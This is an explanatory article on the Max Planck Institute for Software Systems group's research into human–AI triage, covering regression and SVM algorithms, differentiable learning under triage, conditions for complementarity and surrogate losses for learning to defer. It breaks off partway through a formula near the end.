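# Learning under human assistance and triage: the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems research on human–AI teams

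## The problem in 2019: models trained as if they would decide everything

Learning under human assistance is a branch of machine learning in which a model decides some of the cases in a task and people decide the rest. A case is one item that needs a decision, such as an eye image that may show disease or a tweet that may contain hate speech. Researchers also call the subject learning under algorithmic triage, learning to complement humans, or learning to defer to an expert. It involves choosing which cases go to the model and how to train the model for those cases alone.

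Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez's Human-Centric Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany began working on the subject in 2019 with the paper *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019). Abir De, Paramita Koley, Niloy Ganguly and Gomez-Rodriguez wrote the version that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, and Nastaran Okati joined them for the extended version. The group moved on to classification in 2020 and to a more general method in 2021.

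The European Research Council (ERC) funded most of this work through a Starting Grant to Gomez-Rodriguez for a project called HumanML. The grant was worth 1.49 million euros, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant*. GSI's repository record *Human-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) dates it from 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2025, so the first paper predates it. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, lists the two later papers among the project's publications. HumanML also covered more than the division of cases. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes work on people who change their behaviour to obtain a favourable decision, and on counterfactual thinking, or asking how things might have gone otherwise.

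### A good average can hide bad cases

By 2019, models had matched or beaten the average expert at several demanding tasks, which made it attractive to let them take over. As examples of where models could help, De and colleagues mention patients who wait months for a specialist and online publishers who close their comment sections because their staff cannot keep up. Developers mostly trained models for full automation, in which the model decides every case. The group objected that a model can match the experts on average and still do far worse than they do on some cases.

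In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to grade photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. They then compared the network with doctors image by image, taking as correct the grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing the image. The network was wrong on roughly 4% of images and the doctors on roughly 5.5%, so the network was more accurate on average. But its errors clustered. It made none on about 40% of the images, while on about 5% the doctors were less likely to err than the network.

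More training data will not always remove such clusters. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes regions where the available measurements do not determine the answer, and others where the true pattern is too complicated for the chosen type of model. A model may also receive a case unlike anything in its training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. People make mistakes too, but not necessarily on the same cases. A person may also know something that the model does not. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of information withheld from the model because of privacy concerns.

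### Dividing a hundred cases

Suppose that of 100 cases, 60 are plain and 40 are unusual. The model errs on 5% of the plain cases and 40% of the unusual ones, while the person errs on 15% of each.

| Who decides | Errors on the 60 plain cases | Errors on the 40 unusual cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything (full automation) | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| The person decides everything (human alone) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
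| The model takes the plain cases, the person the unusual ones | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The person makes fewer errors than the model overall, but the best arrangement gives the model more than half of the cases. The improvement depends on which cases each of them gets. If the person's 40 cases were chosen at random, the team would make 17.4 errors on average, more than the person would make deciding every case alone.

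In the group's papers, a *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and lower is better. In the example, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. For a prediction on a scale, such as the severity of a disease, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, so a prediction of 3 has a loss of 4 if the right answer is 1. A *triage policy* is the rule that determines whether the model or a person decides each case. The *triage level*, written b, is the largest share of cases that may go to people. This share is limited because people's time is limited and usually costs money.

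In the table, b is 0.4. If the person had time for only 20 cases, b would be 0.2, and the best policy would hand over 20 of the unusual ones. The model would then make 3 errors on the plain cases and 8 on the unusual ones it kept, and the person would make 3, for a total of 14.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, put these pieces into one formula for the team's average loss:

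L(π, m) = E[ (1 − π(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) · ℓ(h, y) ], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ b

Here x stands for the measurements that describe a case and y for its correct answer. The model predicts m(x) and the person predicts h. The triage policy π(x) is 0 when the model decides and 1 when the person does, so only one of the two losses counts for each case. E is the average over all cases, and the condition on the right limits the person's share of cases to b. The task is to find the π and m that together minimize L.

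*Complementarity* means that the team's average result is better than both the person's alone and the model's alone. The teams with 9 and 14 errors both achieve it, the second only narrowly, since the alternatives are 15 and 19 errors. Gomez-Rodriguez describes the aim of the whole project this way in CORDIS's *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, where he speaks of decisions better than a human or an algorithm could reach alone.

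The example is simpler than practice because every case arrives labeled "plain" or "unusual". In the training data, researchers have the right answer and a record or estimate of the person's error, so they can compare the two losses directly. They have neither for a new patient, so the group trains a second model, the *routing model*, to apply the triage policy to new cases. It learns from the training cases, each marked with who should decide it, and routes a new case using only its features. When it sends an unusual case to the model or a plain one to the person, some of the advantage in the table disappears.

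### The reject option: a fixed price for abstaining

The idea that a model should sometimes decline to answer was about fifty years old by 2019. Hendrickx and colleagues trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman, both in 1970. In classification with a reject option, the model either predicts and risks an error, or abstains and incurs a fixed penalty c. If the penalty for an error is 1, the best rule is to predict only when the model is at least 1 − c confident. With c at 0.2, the model abstains whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%. Selective classification, a closely related approach, sets no penalty for abstaining and instead limits how often the model may do so.

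Neither version accounts for the person who decides the cases on which the model abstains. In the hundred-case example, this omission does no harm. With c at 0.2, the model keeps the plain cases, where its error rate is 5%, and abstains on the unusual ones, where it is 40%. This is the division that leaves 9 errors. But suppose the person erred on half of the unusual cases. The model would still abstain on them, because its rule ignores the person's error rate. The team would make 3 errors on the plain cases and 20 on the unusual ones, for a total of 23, compared with 19 under full automation.

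Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) had already identified this weakness in *Predict Responsibly*. A model may be bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, for example, but if the doctor is worse, the model should answer anyway. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty for declining to answer with the loss of whoever decides next. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which that decision-maker has the same loss on every case. In one experiment, they made the decision-maker unreliable on a subgroup by flipping some of its answers with 30% probability, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still outperformed both the model and the decision-maker. The decision-makers in these experiments were classifiers with access to some extra information, standing in for people.

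The loss that Madras and colleagues minimise in *Predict Responsibly* includes the decision-maker's own errors. The group's account of earlier work leaves this out. Okati and colleagues place the paper in a literature where classifiers "just pay a constant cost" each time they defer, which is a fair description of the reject option but not of that loss. The CORDIS article goes further and credits HumanML with "the very first ML algorithm designed specifically to support human-AI decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with work from 2017. The group's contribution was narrower, and it is easiest to see by comparison with the study of eye images.

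### Training first, dividing afterwards

Raghu and colleagues did take the doctors' errors into account. They first trained the grading network on all the training images, as they would have for full automation. They then trained two small networks, one to predict from an image whether doctors would disagree about it (a stand-in for human error) and one to predict whether the grading network would get it wrong. They scored each image by the difference between these predictions. The grading network took the images on which doctors looked weak relative to it, and doctors took the rest. The best division had an error rate of roughly 3.5%, compared with 4% for the network alone.

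Only part of that half-point comes from sending each image to the better judge. Every image the network takes frees some of the doctors' time, which Raghu and colleagues used for additional opinions on the remaining images. The result therefore supports mixed teams in general but does not isolate the effect of dividing the images. The team did significantly better when the researchers ranked images by the actual difference between human and model error, which nobody would know in practice, than when they used the predicted difference. They concluded that better triage might help more than a slightly better diagnostic model.

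The grading network did not change during this. It had learned to do reasonably well on every image, including those it would never grade.

### Choosing the split and the model together

The group changed this step. De and colleagues observed that each way of dividing the cases between people and the model has its own best model. If a person takes the unusual cases, for example, training can fit the model to the plain ones alone instead of compromising between the two kinds. This makes the problem circular, since the best division depends on how well the model does on each case, and that depends on which cases it was trained on. Trying every division isn't feasible, because there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 cases out of 100.

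In *Classification Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2020) apply the same reasoning to classifiers and stress that the model only needs to be accurate on cases similar to those it was trained on. Such limited accuracy would be a serious defect in an ordinary model, but it is acceptable here as long as the routing model sends the other cases to humans.

Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which joint training helps a great deal. Their data contain two groups of cases, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. The model can only separate the two classes with a straight line. A line fitted to all the cases is a compromise between the groups and will probably not separate the classes properly in either. Joint training fits the model together with the rule for deferring, so the larger group can go to the expert and the line can be chosen to separate the classes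 well in the smaller one.

The same paper also shows when this argument fails. If the model can take any form and there is enough data to find the best one, its best prediction for a case is the most probable answer for that case, no matter who handles the others. A model trained for full automation is then already the right one for every split. So different splits have different best models only when the model or the data is limited. Such limits are usual in practice, and they certainly applied to the simple models in the group's first papers, but the gain from training for a particular split should shrink as models become more flexible and data more plentiful.

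Researchers still study methods that train the model first and divide the cases afterwards. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat the two approaches as separate problems that both need solving: single-stage, where the predictor and the deferral rule are learned jointly, and two-stage, where the predictor is already fixed. Only the two-stage approach works for someone who has a finished model and cannot retrain it.

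In the hundred-case example, the second approach produces 9 errors, 3 by the model on the plain cases and 6 by the person. The model was trained on all 100 cases, and it may have made some of its 3 errors because it was also fitted to the unusual ones. Joint training is meant to reduce the model's errors and would leave the person's 6 unchanged.

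## 2019 to 2021: the first algorithms, for regression and support vector machines

The group first tried joint training on two simple kinds of model. *Regression Under Human Assistance* covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as the severity of a disease. *Classification Under Human Assistance*, which De and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in May 2021, covers tasks with two possible answers, such as diseased or healthy. In both papers, the group assumed that the person's expected error on every training case was known. The remaining problem was to choose which cases to give to people, and the group took its algorithms from the mathematics of subset selection.

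### Regression as a choice of cases

Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of a case's features. It adds a penalty for large weights, which keeps the model from fitting noise in the training data. De and colleagues give people a set S of at most n training cases and minimise the combined loss:

ℓ(w, S) = Σ_{i in S} c_i + Σ_{j not in S} [ (y_j − x_j·w)² + λ‖w‖² ], subject to |S| ≤ n

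Here c_i is the person's expected squared error on case i, w is the list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the human error on the cases in S, and the second is the model's loss on the rest. For a fixed S, a standard formula gives the best weights:

w*(S) = (λmI + XXᵀ)⁻¹ X y

X and y hold the features and correct answers for the m cases left to the model, and I is the identity matrix. The weights are therefore easy to find once S is known.

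De and colleagues proved that choosing S is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance of the problem efficiently. They considered the special case where the human error and the penalty are both zero. The task is then to drop n cases so that a linear model fits the remaining ones as closely as possible. This is robust least-squares regression, in which up to n data points are corrupted and nobody knows which ones. Earlier researchers had shown that problem to be NP-hard, and an efficient way of dividing cases between a person and a model would solve it too.

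### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Some subset problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve approximately, because they have diminishing returns. Suppose that F gives a value to every set of items. F is *submodular* if adding an item k to a small set raises the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

F(S ∪ {k}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {k}) − F(T), whenever S is part of T

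A second smoke detector in a house, for example, usually adds less safety than the first.

De and colleagues maximise −log ℓ(S), where ℓ(S) is the loss with the best weights for S. This function is α-submodular, a weaker condition than submodularity. The gain from adding a case to a set is at least 1 − α times the gain from adding it to a larger set that includes the first. If α is 0, the function is submodular, and if α is close to 1, the condition guarantees almost nothing. To bound α, they write log ℓ(S) as the difference of two submodular functions.

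The greedy algorithm starts with S empty. For each remaining case, it refits the weights without that case and computes the new loss. It then gives the person the case that lowers the loss most, and repeats these steps until S contains n cases. Choosing 40 cases out of 100 this way takes 3,220 refits, while trying every possible division would take more than 10²⁸. The running time still grows with the square of the number of training cases.

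A theorem by Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez (2018), in *Non-submodular Function Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint, with Applications*, limits how far this algorithm can fall short of the best choice. Applied to the regression problem, it gives:

log ℓ(∅) − log ℓ(S_greedy) ≥ (1 − α)/(2 − α) · [ log ℓ(∅) − log ℓ(S_best) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so ℓ(∅) is the loss under full automation. Suppose the best choice of cases cuts the loss from 100 to 25, a factor of four. When α is 0, the greedy algorithm achieves at least half of this reduction on the logarithmic scale, a factor of two, so its loss is at most 50. When α is 0.5, it achieves at least a third of the reduction on that scale, so its loss is at most about 63.

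The regression paper omits ℓ(∅) and states the guarantee as a bound on −log ℓ(S) itself, which cannot be right. De and colleagues assume that the human errors add up to at least 1, rescaling the data if necessary. The loss then stays above 1 as long as the model keeps any cases, so −log ℓ(S) is negative. Half of a negative number is larger than the number itself, so this bound would require the greedy algorithm to beat the best possible choice. The mistake comes from the proof by Gatmiry and Gomez Rodriguez, which adds up the gains as if the empty set had value zero. Measuring the gain over full automation, as in the formula above, corrects the error. Rescaling does not affect this gain because it multiplies every loss by the same factor.

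The guarantee has two further conditions. First, the person's expected squared error on each case must be less than q·y², where y is the right answer and q is a constant below 1. If q is 0.25, the person's typical error must be less than half the right answer. No case with a right answer of zero can meet this condition, since the squared error would have to be negative. Some of the group's eye images have a grade of zero, so the guarantee does not strictly cover those datasets. Second, the penalty λ must exceed q/(1 − q) times the largest squared length of any case's feature vector.

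### Why training loss cannot show where to stop

Under these conditions, assigning a case to the person always lowers the training loss. Even when the model is fitted to that case alone, which makes its loss on the case as low as possible, its squared error plus the penalty exceeds q·y², while the person's error is less than q·y². The greedy algorithm therefore always assigns the person the maximum of n cases.

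But a lower training loss does not always mean better predictions. For example, if a case's right answer is 2 and λ equals the squared length of its feature vector, a model fitted to this case alone predicts 1. Its squared error is 1 and the penalty is 1, so the training loss is 2. If the person's expected squared error is 1.6, handing over the case lowers the training loss by 0.4 but raises the prediction error by 0.6. Both conditions hold in this example when q is 0.45.

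The best value of n cannot be found from the training loss alone. It has to be chosen using the error on held-out cases, which play no part in training. De and colleagues showed this by simulating a person with a tiny error (0.0001) on a chosen share of the eye images and a much larger one (0.1 to 0.4, depending on the dataset) on the rest. As n increased, held-out error fell while there were still images that the person could grade well, and then rose.

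### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, −1 and +1, with a boundary w·x + b = 0. The number b, called the offset, allows the boundary to lie away from the origin. SVMs use the hinge loss, which is zero when a case lies on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare and otherwise grows steadily. De and colleagues applied the same loss to the person's scores, so that human and model errors are comparable. They proved that this problem is NP-hard too, again by way of robust least squares, and rewrote it as:

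maximise g(S) − c(S), subject to |S| ≤ n

The first term, g(S), is how much the model's training loss falls when the person handles the cases in S instead. The second, c(S), is the person's total loss on those cases. The difference is the net benefit of the division, which is zero when S is empty.

The function g never falls as S grows, and under certain conditions it is *weakly submodular*. This means that for any group of cases L outside S:

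Σ_{j in L} [ g(S ∪ {j}) − g(S) ] ≥ γ · [ g(S ∪ L) − g(S) ]

The left side adds up the gains from handing over each member of the group on its own, and the right side is γ times the gain from handing over the whole group. For submodular functions γ is 1. When γ is near 0, the gain from a group may be far larger than the sum of its members' separate gains, and an algorithm that considers one case at a time can miss that group. This could happen in one of the paper's synthetic datasets, which has negative cases in the middle and a cluster of positive cases on either side, so no straight line separates the classes well. Handing over one case from a cluster removes little loss beyond that case's own, but handing over the whole cluster allows a line to separate most of the rest.

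For this problem the group used the distorted greedy algorithm, which Harshaw and colleagues introduced in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019). At each step i, counted from 0 to n − 1, the algorithm finds the case k with the highest value of:

(1 − γ/n)^(n−i−1) · [ g(S ∪ {k}) − g(S) ] − c(k)

The algorithm gives that case to the person only if the value is positive. The multiplier starts near e^(−γ) and rises to 1, so human error weighs more heavily against the gain in the early steps. With γ at 1 and n at 20, the multiplier starts at 0.38. A case with a gain of 2 and a human loss of 1 then fails the test at first but passes from the seventh step onwards, if its gain stays the same. The test can leave part of the budget unused, as happened in the synthetic experiments when human error was high.

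Its guarantee is:

g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · g(S_best) − c(S_best)

Suppose the best division reduces the model's loss by 100 and adds 20 in human error, for a net benefit of 80. With γ at 1, the algorithm achieves a net benefit of at least 43. With γ at 0.1, it guarantees only −10.5, which is useless because handing over nothing yields 0.

De and colleagues bound γ from below by comparing the least that a single case can contribute with the most that a group can. For SVMs without an offset b, the bound does not depend on the size of the dataset. With an offset, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. The penalty limits the weights w but not b, so removing a few cases may change b a lot, which shifts the score of every remaining case. The limit on a group's contribution therefore grows with the dataset, while the minimum for a single case does not.

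These bounds are numerically weak. If the longest feature vector has length √λ, the bound on γ is about 0.067 without an offset. With an offset and 400 training cases, it is at most about 0.0011. Without an offset, the bound is at best 0.125, which guarantees about 12% of g(S_best), minus the full human loss. The true γ may be much higher, and De and colleagues call for tighter bounds that better reflect the algorithm's performance in practice. They did not know γ in their experiments and used a procedure from Harshaw and colleagues to guess it.

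### Results on tweets and eye images

On synthetic data with an S-shaped relationship between feature and answer, the regression algorithm gave the model the part of the curve closest to a straight line and gave people the rest. The regression results below come from the extended version of the regression paper, whose real data consisted of about 25,000 tweets and three sets of about 400 eye images each. Three to five crowd workers had scored each tweet for the severity of hate speech. One set of eye images was scored for bleeding in the retina, one for Drusen disease, which causes yellow spots, and one for edema, or swelling. The bleeding and Drusen sets contain the same images.

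De and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with four alternatives:

- a version of Raghu and colleagues' method, which trains the model before dividing the cases
- the distorted greedy algorithm
- an older heuristic for differences of submodular functions
- a robust regression method that hands over the cases it identifies as corrupt

The greedy algorithm had the lowest held-out error at most triage levels, and its advantage was usually statistically significant. The older heuristic was too slow to run on the tweets. In the conference version, which used only about 1,000 tweets, the distorted greedy algorithm and the method of Raghu and colleagues sometimes did slightly better when people took few cases.

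Held-out error levelled off once people took about 30% of the cases. De and colleagues conclude that halving experts' clinical workload would give results similar to having them decide every case. Similar results would not amount to complementarity, where the team does better than both the person and the model. On the synthetic data, some triage levels did achieve this.

The classification experiments used three sets of eye images. The two lowest grades of disease formed one class and the higher grades the other.

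| Dataset | Images | Human-alone error | Better when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor | 400 | 0.15 | Person |
| Stare | 373 | 0.14 | Person |
| Aptos | 705 | 0.20 | Model |

De and colleagues gave people at most 20% of the images, because the bound on γ for SVMs with an offset holds only if enough cases of both classes remain with the model. They compared their method with full automation, the human alone and two methods based on Raghu and colleagues' work. One ranks images by predicted errors, as in the original study, and the other gives people the images closest to the boundary of an SVM trained on all the cases. The distorted greedy algorithm outperformed both of these methods at most triage levels, and the researchers also report teams that beat full automation and the human alone. A randomised variant, which examines only a sample of the cases at each step, performed comparably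 and cut the time per step on Aptos from 10.8 seconds to about 1 second.

The routing model assigned each new image using only its distance from the SVM's boundary. Like the reject option, it relied on the SVM's confidence alone and used no direct information about where the person was likely to err. The boundary-distance method also routes by distance, so the two methods differ mainly in whether the SVM was trained for the cases it would keep. The result is therefore some evidence that joint training itself helps.

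### Simulated experts

Each eye image came with a grade from one expert, which the group treated as the right answer. They then simulated the "human" predictions by adding random noise to that grade, so no clinician graded images specifically for these experiments.

The researchers chose how noisy to make the simulated experts. In the conference version of the regression paper, the expert gives the recorded grade 90% of the time and is otherwise one grade off. In the extended version, the expert gives the recorded grade for an image with no retinal bleeding with an average probability of 6/14, or about 43%. For classification, De and colleagues varied the noise between datasets so that the human-alone error would differ. The errors of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.20 therefore reflect the researchers' settings, not how well doctors grade these images.

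The pattern of the errors is a bigger problem than their number. In the classification experiments, the noise depends only on the grade, so a blurred image is no harder than a sharp one with the same grade. On Messidor, the simulated expert classifies an image with the second-lowest grade correctly about 63% of the time, and one with the highest grade about 98% of the time. The regression paper illustrates its method with two images, both with a Drusen grade of zero. One has yellow spots from another disease, and the algorithm treats it as the difficult one and sends it to the person. In the conference version's simulation, however, the person is equally likely to err on either image.

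Real doctors probably struggle with some of the same images as the model, so handing over those images would help less than in the simulation. Doctors might also do better than the simulated experts, for example because they know the patient's history. The experiments could not have detected this, since a doctor who corrected the original expert's mistake would have counted as wrong.

The simulations show that if people err in the assumed pattern, the method can find a useful division and the routing model can apply it to new images. They provide little evidence of how much a team with real clinicians would gain, or whether clinicians would grade as well if they saw mostly difficult images.

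The tweets are better evidence in one respect, because the human predictions are scores from real people. But the correct answer for each tweet is the average of its three to five scores, so each annotator's own score makes up between a fifth and a third of the answer it is judged against. This makes the annotators look more accurate than they were.

De and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. In the regression paper, they call for experiments in a real application and for methods that estimate human error during use. In the classification paper, they add that their method treats a person's judgements as independent, although one judgement may influence the next when someone reviews many cases in one sitting.

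## 2021: when a team beats the model and the person

The group's first algorithms worked only for ridge regression and support vector machines. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (NeurIPS 2021), Okati and colleagues extended the approach to any model trained by gradient descent, including neural networks. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Before presenting their method, the researchers asked when handing cases to people improves the result.

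### When handing over cases helps

Experts often disagree about a case, and it is tempting to summarise their answers by the average. Okati and colleagues proved that this underestimates the human loss. Suppose the right grade for an eye image is 2, and half of the doctors would answer 1 and the other half 3. The average answer is 2, which has no error. But only one doctor will grade the image, and that doctor's squared error will be 1. In general, with μ as the average answer:

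E[(h − y)²] = (μ − y)² + Var(h)

The last term is the variance of the experts' answers. A triage policy that ignores it would send the experts too many cases they disagree on.

The condition for improving on full automation is weak: people need only have a lower average loss than the model on some group of cases that occurs with positive probability. A triage policy that assigns that group to people and keeps the same model for all other cases then beats full automation. This guarantees an improvement over the model alone, but not over people alone. If people are better on every case, the condition holds for all cases, and the improved policy assigns every case to people.

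To find the best policy for a given model, Okati and colleagues rearrange the team's average loss:

L(π, m) = E[model loss] − E[π(x) · (model loss − human loss)]

The policy π affects only the second term, so the best policy gives a person the cases on which the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold t. If people have time for every case on which they are better, t is 0. Otherwise, t rises until the share of cases above it fits within b.

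This rule can disagree with the reject option. Suppose a person has time for one more case and there are two to choose from. On the first, the model errs 50% of the time and the person 45%. On the second, the model errs 30% of the time and the person 5%. A reject option would give the person the first case, where the model is less sure, and prevent 0.05 errors on average. The threshold rule would give the person the second case and prevent 0.25.

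However, the theorem does not account for ties. In the hundred-case example, the difference is 0.25 for all 40 unusual cases, so a threshold assigns either all of them or none to the person. If the person has time for only 20, the policy needs another way to choose which 20 to assign.

Even with the best policy, a model trained for full automation may not be the best one for the team. For example, a very simple model might predict the same number for every case. If four cases have right answers 1, 1, 1 and 5, its best prediction under full automation is the average, 2. If a person takes the fourth case, the best prediction for the other three is 1, which lowers the model's total squared error on them from 3 to 0.

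Okati and colleagues state this in terms of gradients, which measure how the loss on a case changes as the parameters change. Training for full automation ends when the gradients over all cases average to zero. In the small example, the gradient is 2 for each of the first three cases and −6 for the fourth, so the average is zero with the fourth case and 2 without it. Whenever the gradients on the handed-over cases do not average to zero, further training on the remaining cases lowers the team's loss. This does not apply to a model flexible enough to make the best prediction for every case, which further training cannot improve, as Mozannar and Sontag showed.

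### What complementarity requires

These results also show when a team can beat both of its members. Write M(x) for the model's expected loss on cases with features x, and H(x) for the person's. With no cap on the person's share, each case goes to whichever side has the lower loss, and the team's average loss is:

L = E[ min( M(x), H(x) ) ]

This is lower than both the model's average and the person's average only if each does better than the other on some cases. Complementarity also requires features that distinguish these cases. If the system couldn't distinguish plain cases from unusual ones, the expected loss on every case would be 0.19 for the model and 0.15 for the person, so the best policy would give every case to the person.

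Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, reached similar conclusions in a broader setting, where the final decision may also blend the two predictions. They proved that complementarity is impossible if one side is at least as good on every kind of case, or if each side has the same weight on every kind. They also derived an exact condition. If the person is better on average, as in the hundred-case example, it becomes:

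(E[M] − E[H]) · E[w] < Cov(w, H − M)

Here w(x) is the model's weight, which under triage is 1 for the cases it decides and 0 for the rest. The left side is the added error from giving cases to whichever of the model and the person is worse on average. The covariance on the right measures how closely the model's weight follows its advantage. In the example, the left side is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 and the right side is 0.084. The difference of 0.06 means the team makes six fewer errors per hundred cases than the person.

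A team can outperform both the person and the algorithm even when both struggle with the same cases. In one example from Donahue and colleagues, the person's loss is 1.48 on the first half of the cases and 0.02 on the second, while the algorithm's is 0.53 and 0.47. Giving each half to the one with the lower loss would reduce the average loss to 0.275, compared with 0.75 for the person alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone.

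Teams that combine two answers to the same case must meet a different condition. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that teams combining answers by confidence beat both members only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. Under triage, only one member answers each case, so the average loss depends on how often each member errs on each kind of case, not on whether both would have erred on the same case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) also separates the two settings and notes that there is still no broad understanding of when teams outperform their members.

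### How the gain disappears

Suppose the person in the hundred-case example errs on 10% of the plain cases and 45% of the unusual ones, instead of 15% of each. The model, with error rates of 5% and 40%, is better on both, so full automation is best, with 19 errors.

Too little human time can also prevent complementarity. If the error rates are the original ones but the person has time for only 10 cases, all 10 should be unusual ones. The model then makes 3 errors on the plain cases and 12 on the other 30 unusual ones, and the person makes 1.5 on average. The total is 16.5 errors, fewer than the 19 the model would make alone but more than the 15 the person would make alone. Each unusual case given to the person saves 0.25 errors on average, so the person must take more than 16 of them for the team to beat both. But someone with time for only 10 cases could not decide all 100, so 16.5 may still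 be the best result available.

Routing errors are a third threat. If the routing model sends a share r of each kind of case to the wrong side, the plain cases produce 3 + 6r errors and the unusual ones 6 + 10r:

total errors = 9 + 16r

The advantage over the person is gone when r reaches 0.375. Routing by coin toss, with r at 0.5, would leave 17 errors.

### The training loop and the routing model

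Training starts with the model responsible for every case. In each round, the algorithm subtracts the human loss from the model's loss on each training case and ranks the cases by the result. It keeps the share 1 − b with the lowest values, or all the cases on which the model does better than the human if there are more of those, and trains the model only on the cases it keeps. The losses change as the model learns, so the algorithm ranks the cases again in the next round. In practice, it ranks them within small batches, which adds little computation to ordinary training.

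If the steps are small enough, the team's training loss falls from round to round. Training improves the model on the cases it keeps, and reassigning cases cannot make the division worse. But the loop may settle on a division that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better.

For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, Okati and colleagues prove more. Under further conditions on the loss, the final result exceeds the best possible loss by at most:

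4G²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²)

G limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and the two Λs bound the loss's curvature. The paper presents this as a global convergence guarantee, but the gap need not shrink to zero, however long training continues. The bound is 4 times as large at b = 0.5 as at b = 0, and 25 times as large at b = 0.8. It is also loose, because it stays above zero even at b = 0, where the loop is ordinary training and reaches the optimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so only the weaker guarantee of a local minimum is relevant to them.

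The group trains the routing model after the last round. Its training labels are imperfect because they come from recorded losses, while the best policy depends on expected losses. For example, a model that is usually right about a certain kind of case may have been wrong about the particular case in the training data. Okati and colleagues leave bounds on the routing error to future work, so none of their guarantees limits r.

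### Results on synthetic data, tweets and galaxies

The synthetic test has 72 cases, each with a single feature. The right answers follow a gentle S-curve over two stretches of the feature's range and a steep one over the other two, but the model can fit only one S-curve. The simulated expert's accuracy also varies between stretches. Okati and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| Model trained for | Triage policy | Average squared error |
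|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None; the model decides everything | 0.0053 |
| Full automation | Best policy for this model | 0.0020 |
| Teamwork | Best policy for the fully automated model | 0.0031 |
| Teamwork | Best policy for this model | 0.0009 |

Joint training cuts error to less than half that of the best team built around the fully automated model. But with the wrong triage policy, the jointly trained model does worse than that team because it receives cases it was not trained to handle.

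Based on the variances of the expert's noise, the expert alone would have an error of about 0.0038, so all three teams achieve complementarity. In the best arrangement, the model fits the gentle curve, where the expert is least accurate, and the expert handles the steep stretches. The expert's noise on those stretches contributes about 0.00075 to the error, close to the reported 0.0009. These figures are for the training cases under ideal policies, with no routing errors.

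The real data consisted of 24,783 tweets and 10,000 galaxy images. Crowd workers had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and at least 30 people had classified each galaxy as early type or spiral. The group compared its algorithm with four alternatives:

- training on all cases, then handing over those where the model is least confident
- a method by Bansal and colleagues that assumes people are equally accurate on every case
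- the method of Mozannar and Sontag
- training on all cases, then fitting the group's own routing model

The group's algorithm achieved the lowest test error on both datasets, at b = 0.8 for the tweets and b = 0.6 for the galaxies. The fourth alternative is the most informative comparison because it differs from the group's algorithm mainly in how the model was trained. The first is named after Raghu and colleagues but omits their prediction of human error, so it is a weaker baseline than their actual method. In none of the four does a person decide every case, so beating them does not establish complementarity.

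As with the tweets in the regression paper, the same annotators supplied both the human predictions and the right answers, which this time were decided by majority vote. This again makes people look more accurate than they are. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels and each is independently right 80% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator will agree with the majority 84% of the time. The effect is smaller with 30 annotators.

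### The rival approach: surrogate losses

Mozannar and Sontag had taken another route in 2020. They treat "defer to the person" as one more label that a classifier can choose. The network produces a score for each ordinary label and one for deferral, and converts them into shares p that add up to 1. Counting the team's errors directly gives a loss that is hard to minimise, so they replace it with a surrogate, a smoother loss that gradient descent can handle:

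loss = −log p(right label) − [person is right] · log p(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the person's recorded answer is right and 0 otherwise. The surrogate is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it produces the best possible classifier and deferral rule if the model can take any form and data are unlimited. On an unusual case in the hundred-case example, the most probable label is right 60% of the time and the person 85%. The ideal shares are 0.60/1.85 = 0.32 for that label and 0.85/1.85 = 0.46 for deferral, so the case goes to the person. On a plain case, the most probable label's share is 0.51, so the case stays with the model. This is the threshold rule with t = 0. It needs no separate routing model, but a cap on the person's share of cases has to be added afterwards.

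The consistency guarantee applies to unlimited models, which gain nothing from joint training. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) examined a limited case, in which both the classifier and the deferral rule must be straight lines. It showed that even if some pair of lines makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. On synthetic data where a perfect pair existed, the 2020 surrogate reached 89.1% accuracy and the group's algorithm reached 87.0%.

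They proposed a surrogate that places both terms inside one logarithm:

loss = −2 log( p(right label) + [person is right] · p(defer) )

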